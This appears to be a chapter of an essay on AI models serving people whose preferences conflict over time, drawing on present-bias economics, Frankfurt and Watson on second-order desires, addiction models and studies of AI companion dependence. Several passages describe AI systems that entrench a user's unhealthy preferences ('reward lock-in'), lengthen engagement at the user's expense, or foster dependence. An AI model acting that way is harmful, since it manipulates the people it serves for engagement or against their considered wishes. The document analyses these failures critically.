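An assistant can enforce a plan that its user has outgrown. If Alice's rule came from an anxiety about food that she has since overcome, every refusal works against her recovery. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar failure in training, in which a therapy chatbot learns what its user Charlie values at the start and keeps optimising for that. If Charlie begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may go on encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Carroll and colleagues call the general problem "reward lock-in". It is worse than following outdated preferences, because a system that scores itself by those preferences can have an incentive to keep them in place.

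An expiry date prevents much of this. If Alice's rule ends after three months unless she renews it, she doesn't have to notice that she has outgrown it and argue her way out. People who still want a commitment seem to renew it. In the savings experiment, clients renewed 109 of the 110 locked accounts that reached their chosen date within the first year, though inertia may explain some of that.

An assistant can also fail in the opposite way, by dropping every commitment at the first request. This takes away an option that Alice deliberately chose, even though it may look respectful. She asked for help with the evenings when she would want to give in, and an assistant that lets her drop the rule whenever she asks doesn't provide it. If the assistant won't hold to the rule even until morning, it should tell her so when she sets it, so that she can ask a friend instead or keep the delivery app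 off her phone.

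## When the present wish is an impulse

Even if Alice has never given her assistant a rule about food, she can still place an order tonight that she decided against yesterday and will regret tomorrow. Economists have studied reversals like this for seventy years, and they can explain how someone changes her mind without learning anything new or changing her values. They can also explain why an assistant that sees only Alice's actions will find it hard to recognise an impulse.

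### Why people reverse their own plans

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Robert Strotz (1955) considered someone who plans how to spread a fixed stock of goods over the coming years and can reconsider later. He showed that this person will usually abandon the plan even if nothing unexpected happens, because people give less weight to a pleasure the further away it is. A man may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and that reason stays the same all year. But if he also cares less about the champagne because it is months away, he will care more about it as the date approaches.

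Future dates gain weight as they approach, but this doesn't upset a plan if they all gain in the same proportion. For someone who discounts the future at a constant 10% a year, the relative importance of any two future years stays the same as they approach, so he keeps to his plan. Strotz proved that only a constant rate guarantees this. He suspected that most people are born discounting steeply over the first short delay and slowly after that.

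A common formula for that pattern, known as hyperbolic discounting, divides a reward that is d days away by 1 + d. Under this formula, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 now. A month ahead, the same person prefers $110 in 31 days, worth $3.44, to $100 in 30 days, worth $3.23. When the thirtieth day arrives, the person switches to the $100. Strotz noticed that sellers and recruiters already used this pattern. American car dealers advertised "nothing due for two months", and the US Army offered volunteers a furlough starting on the day they enlisted. Kanwal and Tran cite research that found present bias in how people time their tasks, handle money and keep up medical treatment.

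### The burger in numbers

David Laibson in 1997, and Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin in 1999, used a simpler version called quasi-hyperbolic discounting. A person counts immediate payoffs at full value and multiplies all later ones by a factor, β (beta). If β is 1, she has no present bias, and the lower β is, the stronger the bias. The full model also has a factor that shrinks payoffs a little more with each period of delay, which the calculation here leaves out.

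Suppose Alice's β is 0.5. A burger gives her 6 units of pleasure at dinner and 8 units of discomfort the next day, when she feels ill and disappointed. The day before the dinner, both the pleasure and the discomfort are in the future, so she values ordering at 0.5 × (6 − 8) = −1 and decides against it. At dinner, the pleasure is immediate and only the discomfort is multiplied by β, so she values ordering at 6 − 0.5 × 8 = +2 and orders the burger. Under the long-run criterion, which leaves out the extra weight she gives to the present, ordering is worth 6 − 8 = −2.

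This criterion allows some treats. If the burger made her only 4 units worse off tomorrow, she would approve of it both the day before and at dinner. If it made her more than 12 units worse off, she would turn it down even while hungry. With a β of 0.5, her plan and her choice differ only when the loss is between 6 and 12 units.

Present bias also makes people put off unpleasant tasks. Suppose filling in a tax form causes Alice 6 units of boredom that day and saves her 8 units the next. The day before, she values doing it at +1, but when the time comes she values it at −2 and puts it off. An assistant that reschedules the task every evening, as she asks, serves the same kind of impulse as one that orders the burger.

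How Alice handles an impulse depends on whether she sees it coming. O'Donoghue and Rabin call people naive if they expect to keep to their plans and sophisticated if they correctly predict that they won't. Sophistication can backfire. Suppose Alice has a voucher for one restaurant meal, worth 6 if she uses it tonight, 10 tomorrow and 16 the night after, and she counts any later meal at half its worth. If she is naive, she compares 6 now with half of 16 and waits. Tomorrow she compares 10 with half of 16 and uses the voucher. If she is sophisticated, she knows that she will use it tomorrow, so waiting is worth only half of 10, and she uses it tonight. Telling Alice that she will probably give in tomorrow can therefore make her give in sooner. An assistant that points out a weakness should also offer a way round it, such as keeping the voucher until the third night if she asks it to.

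### The planner and the doers

Hersh Shefrin and Richard Thaler thought that Strotz had described a change of mind but left out the struggle. A person on a diet often wants the dessert and wants to resist it at the same time. *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Shefrin and Thaler 1978, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1981) therefore models a person as a small organisation. It has one "doer" for each period, who controls what the person consumes then and cares about nothing else, and a single "planner", who cares about the whole life. Without the planner, the first doer would borrow against all future income and spend it at once. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) said, in its account of Thaler's Nobel-winning work, that this problem stops people carrying out their best plans even when they can work out what those plans are.

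The planner can restrain a doer in two ways. One is to limit the options, for instance by banning borrowing or paying into a pension that the person can't withdraw from early. The other is to change how the doer feels about the options, for instance through guilt. Shefrin and Thaler assume that guilt makes each unit of consumption less enjoyable, so even a person who successfully holds back gets less enjoyment from what they do consume. This is another reason for an assistant to raise a concern only once. If Alice orders the burger despite repeated reminders, she will enjoy it less and still get the stomach ache.

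Shefrin and Thaler also describe a gentler method, keeping a record. One donut makes no noticeable difference to anyone's weight, so a person who considers each donut separately can approve every one and still end up heavier than she wanted to be. They observe that people often cut down on something simply by counting it, as members of the diet club Weight Watchers do, though they did not test this. An assistant that places Alice's orders already has the record and could show her the month's total when she asks, or on a day she has chosen.

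### What a choice does not reveal

If the assistant knew that Alice's β was 0.5, it could at least identify which of her orders were impulses, but it sees only that she ordered a burger. Another diner, who has no present bias and for whom the burger does only 4 units of harm tomorrow, values ordering it at 6 − 4 = +2. At dinner, both order the burger and want it equally strongly. The assistant could tell them apart only by a choice made in advance, because the day before, the unbiased diner would still order the burger and Alice would not.

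Even a choice made in advance settles which wish to serve only if the person correctly predicted her own pleasure. A diner with no present bias who has just had lunch might expect a burger at dinner to give her 6 units of pleasure, when it will actually give her 10 because she will be hungry by then.

| Diner | Value of ordering, the day before | Value of ordering, at dinner | Value with no extra weight on the present |
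|---|---|---|---|
| Present-biased (β = 0.5, pleasure 6, cost 8) | −1, declines | +2, orders | −2 |
| Unbiased, low cost (β = 1, pleasure 6, cost 4) | +2, orders | +2, orders | +2 |
| Unbiased, underestimates the pleasure (β = 1, expects 6, gets 10, cost 8) | −2, declines | +2, orders | +2 |

The diner who underestimates how much she will enjoy a meal declines it in advance but orders it at dinner, just as the present-biased diner does. The first diner's mistake was the plan, though, so an assistant that held her to it would make her miss a meal worth having.

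*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes an attempt to build this kind of reasoning into software. The program estimates a person's tastes, beliefs and present bias together from the routes the person takes through a simulated neighbourhood with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two donut shops. A naive diner who prefers the café takes the shortest route, which passes a donut shop, and goes in there instead. A sophisticated diner with the same tastes takes a longer route to avoid the donut shop. The program gets much of its information from that detour, which the diner chooses in advance.

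Evans and colleagues tested a program on a diner who bought donuts on two trips and reached the café by the long route on a third. The program, which allowed for present bias, put the probability that the diner prefers the café at 0.59. A version that ignored present bias concluded that the diner preferred donuts and treated the café trip as noise. When the researchers showed the same three trips to 50 people, 54% thought the diner preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. This result is consistent with both the program's estimate and an even split. The study therefore shows that people consider temptation as an explanation, but it gives little evidence that they can reliably detect it. When the researchers asked other participants to explain a single trip with no background information, false beliefs and ordinary preferences explained the trip better than temptation did.

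Evans and colleagues made progress because they assumed in advance which kinds of bias a person might have. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that some such assumption is unavoidable. They treat behaviour as the result of two unknowns: what a person wants, and the process that turns wants into actions, including any biases and errors. Any set of wants can explain any behaviour, given a suitable process. If the assistant assumes nothing about how rational Alice is, her choice of a burger is compatible with her wanting anything.

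Armstrong and Mindermann show that the usual scientific practice of preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help here, because some of the simplest explanations of Alice's behavior are useless. One is that she wants nothing and just happens to act this way. Another is that she wants, at each moment, exactly what she does at that moment, which would mean she has never made a mistake. Any sensible account of her also has an opposite that is about as simple, in which she wants the reverse and always acts against her own wants. In that account, she wants to be ill, and her sensible breakfasts are mistakes.

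Armstrong and Mindermann's proof assumes that the observer already knows everything about how the person behaves, so a longer record wouldn't solve the problem. The observer has to add what they call normative assumptions, judgements about what people plausibly want and what counts as a mistake. They don't think the task is hopeless. People judge one another's preferences every day and often agree, so they must share many of these assumptions. Asking Alice directly helps because it relies on one of them, that people mostly mean what they say. Her answer may still depend on how the assistant asks.

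The assumption that people get better at pursuing their aims with practice, so that their later choices are more reliable, fits someone learning to cook more closely than someone struggling with temptation. People can give in to the same impulse for decades without improving. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies the case where the person does improve. An observer watches someone who starts out acting badly by their own standards and gets better, and tries to infer their aims. The paper proves guarantees for some methods of inference and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

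### When software learns from impulses

This inference problem arises on a larger scale in systems that serve millions of people. Carroll and colleagues note that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning generally treat a user's engagement, such as clicks, as the reward at each step. These systems learn from what people choose in the moment and hardly ever from what they would have chosen in advance.

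*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a party host who refills a guest's empty bowl of potato chips because he wants her to be happy. She may have loved the chips, or she may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. In the paper's model, the platform has only good intentions, so any harm comes from misreading the user.

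The user in the model has an impulsive self and a forward-looking self, and she sees a stream of items such as videos. After each item, the forward-looking self still wants to continue with probability q, and otherwise has had enough. While she wants to continue, each item is worth v to her on average. Every item also takes time she could spend on something worth W. With probability p, an item is so compelling that she moves on to the next on impulse, without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. The forward-looking self opens the app only if she expects the visit to be worthwhile.

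A visit then has two phases. In the first, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, she gains v − W per item. In the second she has had enough but can't stop, and she loses W on each of a further p/(1 − p) items. Her expected gain from the visit is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p),

and the visit lasts 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p) items.

Take v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9. If nothing is moreish, she watches 10 items, gains 5 and leaves. If p rises to 0.8, she watches 14 items and gains only 1. At p = 5/6 she watches 15 and gains nothing, and if p rises any further, she stops visiting. The platform sees session length rise and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when moreishness is all the platform can change, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with zero gain.

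If the platform had instead improved the videos so that the forward-looking self wanted to watch 15, sessions would again have grown from 10 items to 15, but her gain would have risen from 5 to 7.5. The platform cannot tell from session length alone which of these has happened.

Moreish content isn't always bad for her either, since the most compelling videos may also be the most enjoyable. If the average value of an item rises from 1.5 to 2.5 as p goes from 0 to 1, she does best when p is about 0.68 and sessions last about 12 items. A platform that keeps lengthening sessions will push them to about 24 items, where she again gains nothing.

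This is a theoretical model, and the exact zero depends on a user who knows what a visit is worth to her. Someone who underestimates her own weakness could keep opening the app even though it leaves her worse off. But the same problem arises for a chat assistant whose developer judges it by how long people talk to it. An assistant that ends every answer by offering one more thing may be raising p, and the conversation logs would look much the same if its answers had become more useful. A person's decision to come back the next day is better evidence of usefulness than her next message, because she usually faces less temptation when she makes it.

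In a randomised experiment reported in *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song temporarily paid some smartphone users to use social media less. These users were still using it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that the apps are habit-forming. Other users got a tool for limiting their own future screen time, and it reduced their use substantially. Like the savers in the Philippines who locked their accounts, they chose in advance to restrain themselves. From a model fitted to these results, the researchers estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

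That figure depends on a benchmark for how much people would use their phones without self-control problems, which the researchers define as use without the pull of temptation. Kleinberg and colleagues openly make a similar choice by treating the forward-looking self's preferences as the person's "actual" ones. Critics of the long-run criterion reject this choice.

### Is the long-run self the real one?

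The first argument for the long-run criterion is that most of Alice's selves agree with it. She rejects the burger the day before, and would have rejected it a week or a month before, because β shrinks the pleasure and the cost alike when both are in the future. She rejects it again the morning after, when only the cost remains. She approves of it only at dinner. Her judgement in advance is also stable, since it doesn't depend on which earlier day she makes it.

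Strotz relied on something like this in considering which decisions to leave to people. He was confident that people could sensibly plan their saving and spending for the rest of their lives, so long as the plan started a couple of years from now. He worried about decisions that bring immediate pleasure and leave the person worse off later. But he also thought that a person over time is "an infinity of individuals", and compared them to brothers who take turns controlling a family estate. Each brother divides the proceeds according to his own affections, and the arrangement gives no way to tell whose division is right.

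Shefrin and Thaler noticed a gap between Strotz's model and his advice. In their example, a man would rather have fish for dinner when he thinks about it at three in the afternoon, but at dinner time he would rather have meat. If he shops at three and knows his preference will change, the change alone gives him no reason to buy one over the other. Buying the fish makes sense only if he thinks his afternoon preference is the right one. They contrast him with a man who always orders too much in restaurants because he is hungry and the kitchen smells good. This man knows he does this and would order the right amount by phone at three o'clock, so choosing early corrects what he recognises as a bias. Shefrin and Thaler conclude that Strotz's confidence in distant choices rests on a value judgement, and they complete the model by assuming that the person shares it.

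Three sets of critics think economists have no right to assume this on everyone's behalf. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), count one option as clearly better for a person only if she never chooses the other when both are available. Alice chooses the salad in advance and the burger at dinner, so by this standard neither is clearly better for her. Bernheim and Rangel would disregard one of her choices if there were independent evidence that she had misunderstood it, for example by misreading the menu. The fact that a choice was immediate isn't such evidence.

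Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer deny that the conflict requires two selves. In *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), they describe a person with one consistent set of preferences, which covers menus as well as the dishes on them. Alice may prefer a menu with only salad to one with salad and burgers, because resisting a burger takes effort. If she faces the longer menu, ordering the burger may be her best choice, given the effort of resisting it. Gul and Pesendorfer also object to economists who act as therapists and correct people's goals.

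In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Robert Sugden objects to the idea that each person has an inner rational agent whose preferences would appear if psychology stopped distorting them. He sees no reason to believe in such an agent. On his view, Alice can regard both the plan and the burger as her own choices, and she owes nobody an explanation for the difference.

Alice's reversal may not be a sign of faulty reasoning. A defender of the criterion might disagree on the grounds that a rational person would be consistent, but Galperti and Strulovici (2013) argue in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency* that a truly forward-looking person is necessarily inconsistent over time, because she cares about her overall well-being in every future period and not only about her pleasure at each moment. Her well-being on Tuesday already includes some concern for Wednesday, so if she cares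 on Monday about both days, Wednesday counts more than once.

The critics are right that we can't tell from β which choice is the mistake, as the diner who underestimates her pleasure illustrates. They are less convincing if they mean that nobody can ever tell, because the man in the restaurant can tell in his own case, and so can people who set limits on their own phones. An assistant needs to know whether this person trusts her plans more than her cravings for this kind of choice, and it doesn't need a theory that favors the long-run self for everyone.

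### What the assistant can do at dinner time

When Alice has made that clear, the assistant can treat a sudden order as a likely impulse and mention the plan once before doing as she asks. When she hasn't, the assistant should not estimate her β from her order history and use it to give her requests less weight without telling her. The estimate would depend on assumptions about her that she has never seen, and it could easily come out below 1 for anyone who sometimes changes their mind.

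A better approach is to let Alice choose at a different time. The assistant can offer to take her dinner order at three in the afternoon, as the man in the restaurant would have liked, and let her change it at dinner. This keeps all her options open and gives the assistant a choice she made in advance, which it otherwise lacks. Alice should decide what time it asks, because her hunger then will affect her answer.

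If she orders a salad at three but switches to a burger most evenings, the assistant can ask her at the weekend how she felt about those dinners. If she says she regretted them, she might want a firmer rule. If she says they were the best part of her day, the three o'clock question is a nuisance and the assistant should stop asking it.

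## When the person rejects their own desire: addiction and second-order desires

The man who over-orders in restaurants wants one amount of food at three o'clock and another at dinner. Someone with an addiction can have conflicting desires at the same moment, as when he places a bet while wishing he had no urge to bet. An assistant that only compares what he wants today with what he wanted yesterday will miss part of this conflict, so it also has to know what he thinks of the desire he is acting on.

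### Frankfurt's three addicts

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of this conflict in his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. Watson reprinted it in *Free Will* (1982) next to his own criticism of it. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire about which desires to have. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better, but doesn't want to take the drug. Often, though, a person wants a particular desire to be the one he acts on, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

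He then describes three addicts who have the same physical condition and always give in to it. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to resist it, but fails. The wanton may want both to take the drug and to avoid it, but he has no preference about which desire he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and if the craving faded he would try to bring it back.

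Frankfurt used his cases of addiction to explain free will and responsibility, and he gave no advice on how others should treat the people in them. But an assistant might have reason to answer the same request differently in each case. Suppose that Daniel, who has a gambling addiction, asks his assistant at midnight to open a betting site and deposit £200.

If Daniel is an unwilling addict, the request comes from a desire he is trying to defeat, and the assistant has good reason to hold back and offer what he would rather have, perhaps a blocking tool or a call to his brother. If he is a willing addict, Frankfurt would say he bets freely, even though he couldn't have stopped himself. He resembles Feinberg's patient who knows the risk and thinks the pleasure is worth it, so the assistant should state its concern once and open the betting site, unless losing the bet would ruin him.

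If Daniel is a wanton, he has no higher wish for the assistant to serve, so if it told him he wanted to stop "deep down", it would be making that up. Frankfurt thought that adults act wantonly some of the time, and many people have a habit they have never thought to approve or reject. The assistant can then consider only the request and the stakes, though it can ask Daniel on another day what he thinks of his gambling.

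The law and the risk of overdose give an assistant reasons to refuse to help an addict get a drug, whether or not he wants to be addicted. But refusing can also be dangerous. A heavy drinker who stops suddenly can have seizures, so an assistant that cancelled an unwilling drinker's alcohol order could put him in hospital. It should help him see a doctor before it helps him stop drinking.

### Why should the higher desire win?

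Frankfurt's account seems to imply that the assistant should side with the second-order desire, but Watson asked what gives that desire its authority. A second-order desire is still a desire, so adding one to Daniel's conflict doesn't settle which desire should win. He might not care which of his second-order desires wins, and would then be a wanton one level up. A third-order desire could settle the matter only if something gave that desire authority, and the same problem would arise at every higher level. Frankfurt had foreseen this regress and answered that a person can end it by committing himself decisively to one desire, which leaves no further question to ask. Watson thought this arbitrary because it amounts to refusing to continue the regress.

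Watson instead distinguished desiring something from valuing it. In his example, a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet but sees nothing good in doing it. For Watson, a person's values are the aims and principles that, in a cool and honest moment, he would say make up a good life. People usually apply these values to actions rather than to their own desires. They first ask what is worth doing, and only then wish they wanted to do it.

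This makes the assistant's task a little easier, because Daniel can probably say whether he thinks his gambling is worth what it costs him, while few people could say what they want to want.

### Desires that come from shame

Some people reject a desire only because others taught them to be ashamed of it. Watson's examples are a person who feels guilty about moving away from family, and another who can't bring himself to divorce although he sees no reason to stay married. He thinks such feelings, like hunger, are not the person's own judgement.

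A harder case is a gay man, brought up to think his attraction to men is sinful, who asks an assistant to help him stop feeling it. Like the unwilling addict, he has a desire, rejects it and fights it. An assistant that always sided with the second-order desire would help him try to suppress his sexuality, which medical bodies warn is harmful and doesn't work. Watson's test may not help, because even in a cool moment the man might sincerely defend the belief that his attraction is sinful. Watson admits that neither his account nor Frankfurt's deals with where a person's attitudes came from. The conditioned citizens of *Brave New World*, for example, could want exactly the desires they have.

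Frankfurt (2005), in his 2004 Stanford lectures *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, thinks people make an attitude their own by accepting it now, whatever caused it. This isn't enough for an assistant, which has to decide what to help with. It can also look at where the harm comes from. Daniel's gambling empties his bank account whether or not anyone disapproves, while much of the gay man's suffering comes from other people's disapproval. If a person's only complaint about a desire is what others would think of it, the assistant should talk with them about that pressure before helping them fight the desire.

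### Frankfurt's later replies

Frankfurt worked on the regress for decades, and *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) follows two of his attempts to solve it. In the first, Frankfurt compared deciding about a desire to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column and has no reason to doubt the result can stop checking without being arbitrary, although he could always check again. Likewise, a person identifies with a desire when he decides in its favour and has no remaining conflict about it. In 1992 Frankfurt added that the person must be satisfied, meaning that he has no inclination to change his condition.

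By 2004 Frankfurt was describing identification as something people mostly do without noticing. He argues that a desire on its own doesn't give a person a reason to act. "What it gives him is a problem", namely whether to accept the desire or shut it out. If he shuts it out, it may still overpower him, but it has no more authority than a tyrant. On this view, if Daniel has truly rejected his urge, it gives him no reason at all to open the site.

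The philosopher David Velleman suspected that people who disown a desire are deceiving themselves. He pointed to Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father and, on Velleman's reading, became ill because he would admit only to the love. Frankfurt replied that rejecting a desire is different from repressing it, because the person can remain fully aware of a desire they reject. Peeters sides with Velleman. He imagines a student who is jealous of a rival's grade and chooses to "identify" with his wish to congratulate the rival, perhaps because he wants to look like a good loser. Daniel might similarly tell his assistant that the gambling "isn't really me" because he would like that to be true. He can still want help with the gambling, though, so self-deception is a weaker objection to helping him than to Frankfurt's theory.

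Frankfurt's later view has a worse consequence for an assistant. He says that people can accept a desire "in weary resignation" as well as gladly. A gambler who has failed to quit ten times may feel no inclination to try again. By Frankfurt's standard, the gambler has made the desire his own and looks like a willing addict. An assistant shouldn't mistake his exhaustion for approval, just as a friend wouldn't.

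### Is the bet a choice or a mistake?

Economists disagree about addiction, and their disagreement bears directly on whether to place the bet. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988) treats addictive behaviour as the plan of someone who looks ahead. In their model, past use lowers well-being but makes further use more valuable. Suppose a newcomer's day is worth 10 without gambling and 13 with it, while a habitual gambler's day is worth 4 without it and 9 with it. The habitual gambler is worse off either way, but betting adds 5 to his day, compared with 3 for the newcomer. On this account, he foresaw this when he started, and he carries on because he would lose more by stopping than he would gain.

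An assistant that accepted this account would place Daniel's bet. It could still give him accurate odds and a running total of his losses, since he plans with whatever information he has. If he decided to stop, it would help him stop at once, because Becker and Murphy expect strong addictions to end abruptly. (For alcohol, that advice needs a doctor.)

In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004), Bernheim and Rangel, the critics of the long-run criterion, argue that much addictive use is a mistake. In their model, a person is normally in a "cold" state and chooses what he prefers. Cues he has learned to associate with the drug can put him into a "hot" state, in which he uses it regardless of his preferences. Past use makes the hot state more likely, and he can make it less likely by avoiding the cues or entering treatment.

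On this account, a bet that Daniel places in the hot state is not evidence of whether he wants to gamble. Refusing to help him bet at midnight is a late and clumsy remedy, and removing the cues would do more good. If he sees betting odds on 20 evenings a month and each time has a 40% chance of entering the hot state and betting, he will bet about 8 times. If the assistant gives him the football news without the odds on half of those evenings, he will bet about 4 times, and the assistant will not have refused him anything. The assistant should get his agreement to this while he is calm. Frequent reminders of his promise not to gamble could backfire, because they may be cues too.

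Becker and Murphy's supporters point out that smokers look ahead. Becker, Murphy and Michael Grossman found in 1994 that Americans' cigarette consumption depended on future prices as well as present ones. But Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi showed in 2001 that smokers with present bias would also react to a price rise before it came, so the finding doesn't show that smokers approve of their smoking. The rational account also doesn't easily explain why some smokers in the Philippines staked their own money on quitting, since someone who smokes by choice gains nothing from a penalty for smoking. Most smokers turned the contract down, though, perhaps because they were content to smoke or doubted that they could quit.

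Bernheim and Rangel's model probably fits people who say they want to stop, and Becker and Murphy's fits some who don't. An assistant that applies either model to everyone will misjudge many people. Even in Bernheim and Rangel's model, some drug use is a calm, deliberate choice.

### What craving does to a stated wish

Many people with addictions fit none of Frankfurt's three types, because they are ambivalent. In surveys by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about two-thirds of American adult smokers want to quit, around half try in a given year, and fewer than one in ten succeed. Someone can want to quit and also dread life without cigarettes. Frankfurt thought that a person whose second-order desires are in unresolved conflict may have no second-order volition. The assistant then has no settled second-order wish to defer to, and shouldn't choose the more respectable of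 the conflicting desires for them.

Counsellors who use motivational interviewing, a method that William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed for treating addiction, regard ambivalence as normal. They avoid arguing for change, because an ambivalent person tends to respond by defending the habit. Instead, they ask questions that bring out the person's own reasons for changing.

Cravings also change what people say they want. Badger, Bickel and colleagues (2007) asked a small group of heroin users in treatment how much they valued an extra dose of buprenorphine, a substitute drug. They valued it more just before their regular dose, when they were craving, than just after it, even if they would not receive the extra dose for five days. So a craving, like hunger, distorts plans as well as immediate choices. Watson, a philosopher, also noticed that some desires temporarily change a person's judgement,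 so that he calls the thing worthwhile only while he wants it. If Daniel praises gambling only at midnight, the assistant should give that praise little weight. It should also be somewhat cautious about a resolution he makes the morning after a heavy loss.

### Weakness of will is not addiction

Philosophers use the Greek word akrasia for acting against one's own better judgement. A woman who watches another episode when she thinks she should finish her tax return is akratic but not addicted to television. The willing addict is addicted but not akratic, because he does what he thinks best. The unwilling addict acts against his judgement, but as Frankfurt describes him he can't do otherwise, so many philosophers would call his behaviour compulsion rather than weakness of will.

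Watson concedes that his distinction between desiring and valuing doesn't separate weakness from compulsion, because in both cases a person acts on something other than his values. He quotes a test suggested by A. J. Ayer, which is whether the person's decisions make any difference to what he does. According to Ayer, the kleptomaniac's decisions don't, because he will steal whatever he resolves to do.

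Few real addictions are so absolute. In contingency management, a treatment that rewards patients with vouchers for drug-free urine tests, many people abstain while they can earn the vouchers. The assistant can still ask a milder version of Ayer's question, which is whether deciding to stop usually works for this person. If it does, one timely reminder may be enough. If he has decided to stop many times and failed, another reminder will mostly add guilt, and he is better off with treatment and with blocks that he sets up before the craving starts.

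### When the assistant is the habit

A person can also come to depend on the assistant itself. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied AI companions, chatbots that people use for company or emotional support. They collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities, more than half from one devoted to the companion app Replika. They used a language model to extract 8,207 interactions between users and companions, and grouped these by the companion's role. Friends (36%) and romantic partners (31%) were the most common of the ten roles. They then used the model to check for six signs of behavioural addiction, including using the chatbot to regulate mood, disruption of daily life and repeated failure to quit.

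Mood regulation was the most common sign in every role. Signs that the companion dominated a person's thoughts and routines appeared in 32% of interactions with soulmates and 29% with romantic partners. Disruption of daily life was more common with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%), even though those roles sound safer. People whose lives are already in trouble may be more likely to look for a coach, and the study can't rule this out because it didn't follow users over time.

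These figures don't measure how many users are addicted, because the posts come from people who chose to write about their companions, the percentages count interactions rather than people, and nobody diagnosed the users. The model's labels for the addiction signs matched human judgements 80% of the time on a small sample. Mild behaviour can also count as a sign of addiction. One user sent her AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito and ended up blushing and distracted at work, which the researchers count as two signs, though she may just have been enjoying herself.

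When an assistant has to decide which of a person's desires to serve, repeated failed attempts to quit are the most telling sign, because someone who keeps trying to leave has rejected the desire to stay. Using an AI to regulate mood is much weaker evidence, since people also listen to music to feel better. One user wrote that she was anxious whenever she was away from her AI boyfriend, but felt bad while chatting with him because he was fake. She sounds ambivalent, and neither unlimited company nor a sudden cut-off clearly serves her.

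In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) review research suggesting that AI companions can reduce loneliness in people who already have moderate social networks, but that relying on them for emotional support over a long period risks dependence. They argue that training on immediate satisfaction rewards the comfort companions give and misses the later harm, though they don't blame training alone. If a user says she wants to use her companion less, it has a conflict of interest that Daniel's assistant lacks, because it is the thing she is trying to use less and its developer may profit if she fails.

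Agarwal and colleagues suggest prompts to reflect on usage, encouragement to see people offline, and easy ways to leave, such as deleting an account. They tested none of these. One post in their data suggests that encouragement can go wrong. A user told a companion named Riku some good news and was shocked when Riku replied that they should tell real people too. People who are content with their companion, or who haven't asked for help, will probably hear such advice as rejection. A companion should make it easy for everyone to leave, but should suggest cutting down only to people who have said they want to.

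### Finding out without guessing

A log of Daniel's midnight bets would look the same whether he was a willing or an unwilling addict. His efforts to restrain himself are better evidence of which he is. In Great Britain, people can register with GAMSTOP, a scheme that blocks them from licensed gambling websites for a period they choose. If Daniel mentions that he has registered and then asks for a site that the scheme doesn't cover, the assistant should decline to find one, because he registered in order to be stopped when he wanted to gamble.

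Without a sign like that, the assistant has to ask, and it should choose a calm moment. It could say, "Would you like help gambling less, or should I treat it like anything else you ask for?" The wording should make both answers easy to give, and "I don't know" should be acceptable. If Daniel wants help, the assistant can ask why, and whether he would still want it if nobody ever found out that he gambled. If he would, shame is less likely to be the reason. They can then agree on what the assistant should do if he later asks for help gambling, when the agreement ends, and how he can cancel it sooner, as with any standing instruction.

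The assistant will still make mistakes. It might treat a willing gambler as unwilling, which insults him and interferes with a pleasure he has thought about and chosen. Or it might treat an unwilling gambler as willing and help him place a bet he is trying to resist, perhaps on a night when he had nearly held out. If the bet is £5, the first mistake is probably worse, since he would lose little and an uninvited refusal is intrusive. If he is betting his savings, the second is much worse, and a willing gambler who had to wait until morning would miss only one match. If Daniel says he has given up trying to stop, the assistant shouldn't keep raising it, but it can ask whether he would like it to bring the subject up again in a few months.

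## Measuring the assistant's influence against a baseline

If Daniel's assistant has spent a year mixing betting odds into his football news, it has probably affected how he answers when it asks whether he wants to gamble less. How much it has affected him depends on what he would want otherwise. If all his friends bet on matches, he might have started betting anyway. So any claim that the assistant influenced Daniel needs a baseline, which could be Daniel a year ago, Daniel with a different news app, or Daniel with no assistant. The first is the easiest to use, but it proves little, because people change in a year whatever software they use.

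Carroll and colleagues compare how a person's preferences change with how they would have changed if the assistant had done nothing. The latter is the person's natural preference evolution, and influence is any departure from it.

### A model in which the person changes too

Engineers who train software with rewards usually describe its task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the system takes an action, the action leads to a new state, and a reward function scores what happened. The reward function never changes. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ (theta), for the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how they judge things at that moment, including preferences, beliefs and mood. Each value of θ is, in effect, a possible self. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process has five parts:

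- S, the possible states of the world, such as whether there is a burger on Alice's table.
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person.
- A, the actions open to the assistant, one of which is to do nothing.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a, taken in state s with a person in cognitive state θ, leads to state s′ and cognitive state θ′.
- R(s, a, s′; θ), the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to that step.

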